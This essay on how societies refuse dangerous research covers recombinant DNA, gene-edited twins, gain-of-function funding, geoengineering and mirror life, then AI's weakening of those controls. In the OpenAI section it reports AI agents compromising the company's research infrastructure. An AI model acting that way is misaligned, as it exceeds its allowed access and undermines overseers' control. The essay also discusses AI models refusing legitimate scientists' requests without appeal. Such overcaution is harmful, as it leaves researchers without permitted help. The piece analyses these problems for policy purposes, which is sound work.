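| SCoPEx, 2021–24 | A Swedish company, then Harvard | Cancelling the flight, then the project | The experiment never flew, but other people released particles |
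| Mirror life, since 2024 | Scientists, then some funders and the US government | Voluntary commitments and limits on funding | Nobody is known to have made it |

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they understood the risks. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed that most of the work could resume with suitable precautions. The National Institutes of Health turned the precautions into rules for its grant holders in 1976. The pause held, but it was an easy case because few laboratories could do the experiments, their leaders knew one another, and they were giving up months of work rather than a whole field.

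Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in ways its descendants can inherit. In October 2015, a UNESCO panel called for a halt, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *UNESCO bioethics panel calls for moratorium on human genome editing* (2015). Two months later, a summit convened by American, Chinese and British academies said it would be "irresponsible to proceed" before scientists knew more about the risks and society broadly agreed. The academies had no power to regulate anyone, as Genetic Literacy Project's *International CRISPR summit ends in human genome editing slow down* (2015) noted.

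In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison. He needed help from doctors and embryologists, and several foreign scientists knew something of his plans. Any of them could have raised the alarm, but none did so in time.

The United States has mostly used funding to control pathogen research. In October 2014 it stopped new funding for work that might make influenza and two other kinds of virus more dangerous, then allowed it again in December 2017 under case-by-case review. President Trump ordered another pause in May 2025, the day before new oversight rules were due to take effect. Research institutions had already prepared for those rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.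 Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025) reported that officials had 120 days to replace the rules. They took more than fourteen months.

The U.S. government's replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bans federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous in specified ways. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals fall under the ban. An independent review body can audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists say fall outside it. Violators can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

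The policy leaves two large gaps. It cannot stop all privately funded work without a new law, though institutions that receive federal money must report such work. It also allows purely computational research, even to design new biological agents, unless the research involves a country or organisation on a list of concern. An interagency group will monitor AI in biology, but Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out that the policy doesn't ban the use of AI in hazardous projects.

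SCoPEx was a Harvard project to study whether particles high in the atmosphere could reflect sunlight and cool the Earth. The team planned a balloon flight in Sweden in 2021 to test its equipment, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected to the technology and to the lack of consultation. The Swedish Space Corporation cancelled the flight, and Harvard ended the project in 2024. By then an American start-up, Make Sunsets, had released sulphur dioxide from balloons without any comparable review. The objectors had stopped a team with an advisory committee and a university's reputation to protect, but they could not put the same pressure on the start-up.

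### Mirror life

Mirror life would consist of organisms made from mirror images of the molecules in all known life. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which might evade immune systems and spread through the environment. Some of the 38 had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, and they didn't believe anyone was still trying to make the bacteria, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. According to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), mirror life still didn't exist in November 2026, but scientists might be able to create it in 10 to 30 years.

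Mirror life should be one of the easiest kinds of research to refuse, because nearly everyone who has studied the risk agrees and nobody has to give up a working technology. *Nuclear Before Trinity* (2026), a blog essay, contrasts it with recombinant DNA, which had enormous benefits. But the essay notes that the Asilomar pause ended once scientists had guidelines, while a ban on mirror life might have to last indefinitely.

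Yet Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that prevention is proving difficult. One problem is deciding where to stop. Mirror-image molecules could lead to better medicines, and a brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, published by UNU, rates their risks as low but considers self-replicating mirror cells a possible catastrophe. In *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025) therefore want scientists and the public to discuss the benefits and risks of the earlier technologies, with points along the way for deciding whether to continue.

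The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended starting with a code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for regulation. However, *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that any system of rules must plan for some people to break them. With most dangerous technologies, other protections limit the damage from a violation, but with mirror life, a single violation might cause harm that can't be undone.

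Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. They want the United States to commit never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so. The calculation above supports them. If research can't provide much of a defence, D is close to zero. With H at 1,000 and B at 10, a country should then refuse unless the chance that somebody else will go ahead is above 99%.

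They also want the United States to work openly with China. When the two countries' presidents met in September 2026, they agreed to hold talks on AI and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) does not mention mirror life among the results.

### What AI can bypass

These refusals depended on scientists needing many other people's cooperation. Funders could withhold money, universities could forbid the work, and journals could decline to publish it. Trained colleagues could refuse to help, or could tell someone what was happening. An AI system that plans a project, writes the code and analyses the results reduces the number of people who have to agree.

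The loss of human colleagues who could report the work may matter most. A secret is harder to keep when ten people know it than when one does, although He Jiankui's project shows that people don't always speak up. An AI agent doesn't tell outsiders about a project unless someone has designed it to report what it sees. Funders also lose influence when a project that once required a team's salaries costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Journals have little influence over someone who wants the result but not the credit, and no university ethics committee reviews the work of a person using rented computers at home.

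How much control a society keeps depends on the field. A mathematician looking for a fast way to factor large numbers, which could break much of today's encryption, needs only a computer. A biologist still needs materials and a laboratory, so suppliers can check who is ordering, and companies that run robotic laboratories can turn customers away.

Such controls work best when people need several things and can't easily get any of them elsewhere. Suppose a dangerous project requires a capable AI model, restricted materials and a laboratory, and someone has a 50% chance of obtaining each. If those chances are independent, the chance of obtaining all three is 12.5%. But if ten companies offer suitable models, and each independently has a 90% chance of refusing the request, the chance that all ten refuse is only about 35%. Even strict companies therefore provide weak protection if the person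 can keep asking until one agrees.

Computing power is easier to control than software because it depends on chips and data centres, which governments can locate. But Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so a rule that covered only them would miss most of it, though it might still cover the most capable systems. Such a rule would also do little about models whose weights people have already downloaded, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

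Laws can cover private laboratories that funding rules don't, and can require suppliers to check their customers. They work only where a government can detect violations and chooses to enforce them. Punishing a violator, as happened with He, may deter the next person, but it would come too late if someone had already created mirror life.

### Companies as gatekeepers

AI developers can refuse requests that no funder or ethics committee will see. For example, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all train their models to decline some requests about biological weapons. For someone working alone, such a refusal may be the first control on their research.

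Training models to refuse some research requests also gives a few companies a say over research that voters never gave them. A vaccine scientist may ask some of the same questions as someone building a weapon, get no answer, and have nobody to appeal to. A company could also refuse topics that are only embarrassing or bad for business. Kitcher's well-ordered science would base such decisions on what informed people would choose, but a company's refusals depend on its own policies and on how well it trained the model to follow them.

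The US pathogen policy sets a better standard. Its independent review body has to name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and publish a report on its recommendations every year. Governments could ask AI companies to publish the kinds of research they refuse, report how often they turn away legitimate scientists, and let outsiders hear appeals. Companies would have good reason to keep some details secret, because a precise list of forbidden questions could itself be an information hazard, but an outside reviewer could still see the full list.

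### Where OpenAI's computing went

AI research is the best current test, since agents already do part of it and it needs no laboratory beyond a data centre. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on the latest models it planned to release, though it continued some of that work to test new security measures.

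On August 7, preliminary evidence suggested that a model called Astra might have cyber capabilities at the "critical" level of OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI then required researchers to run Astra in more secure environments. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

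These percentages are enough to work out how the computing was divided. If the total before the restriction was 100, the amounts were roughly:

| Models | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Astra class | 25 | 10 |
| All others | 75 | 87 |
| Total | 100 | 98 |

Researchers cut the restricted work by more than half but the total by only about 2%. The figures cover one week of reinforcement learning at one company, so other changes may have contributed. But researchers also told OpenAI they had found other uses for computing they could no longer use on Astra.

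Moving to other models was a sensible response if Astra was the only danger, but the restriction would have failed if the aim had been to slow AI research as a whole. A biologist who switches from mirror bacteria to malaria has left the dangerous work behind, but an AI researcher who switches models may still discover methods that make the next restricted model more capable.

OpenAI's pause was also a delay rather than a refusal. The Signal (2026), a newsletter on AI, reported on August 19 that the company was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, but within months outside researchers were testing GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI itself had found the problem, chosen the remedy and decided when to resume.

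The company doesn't think this is enough. It wrote that rapid self-improvement by AI isn't necessarily something to pursue, and that whether to proceed should depend on preserving human control and on informed democratic choices. It wants the law to require AI companies to publish their progress towards self-improvement. It is still trying to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### Bills in Congress and a proposed compact

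Three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI were before the US Congress on December 4, 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This requirement could keep a dangerous model off the market, but a company could still use the model internally to do research, including research on its successor.

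The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to letting a government refuse a line of AI research. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow officials to require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, four months after OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher.

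A national limit could also push the work abroad. On November 30, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out plans for a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026).

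The four subjects don't include a limit on research, but countries would need independent checks to enforce one. Inspectors would have to see all of a company's computing. In August, for example, an inspector who saw only the figures for Astra would have reported a cut of 59%.
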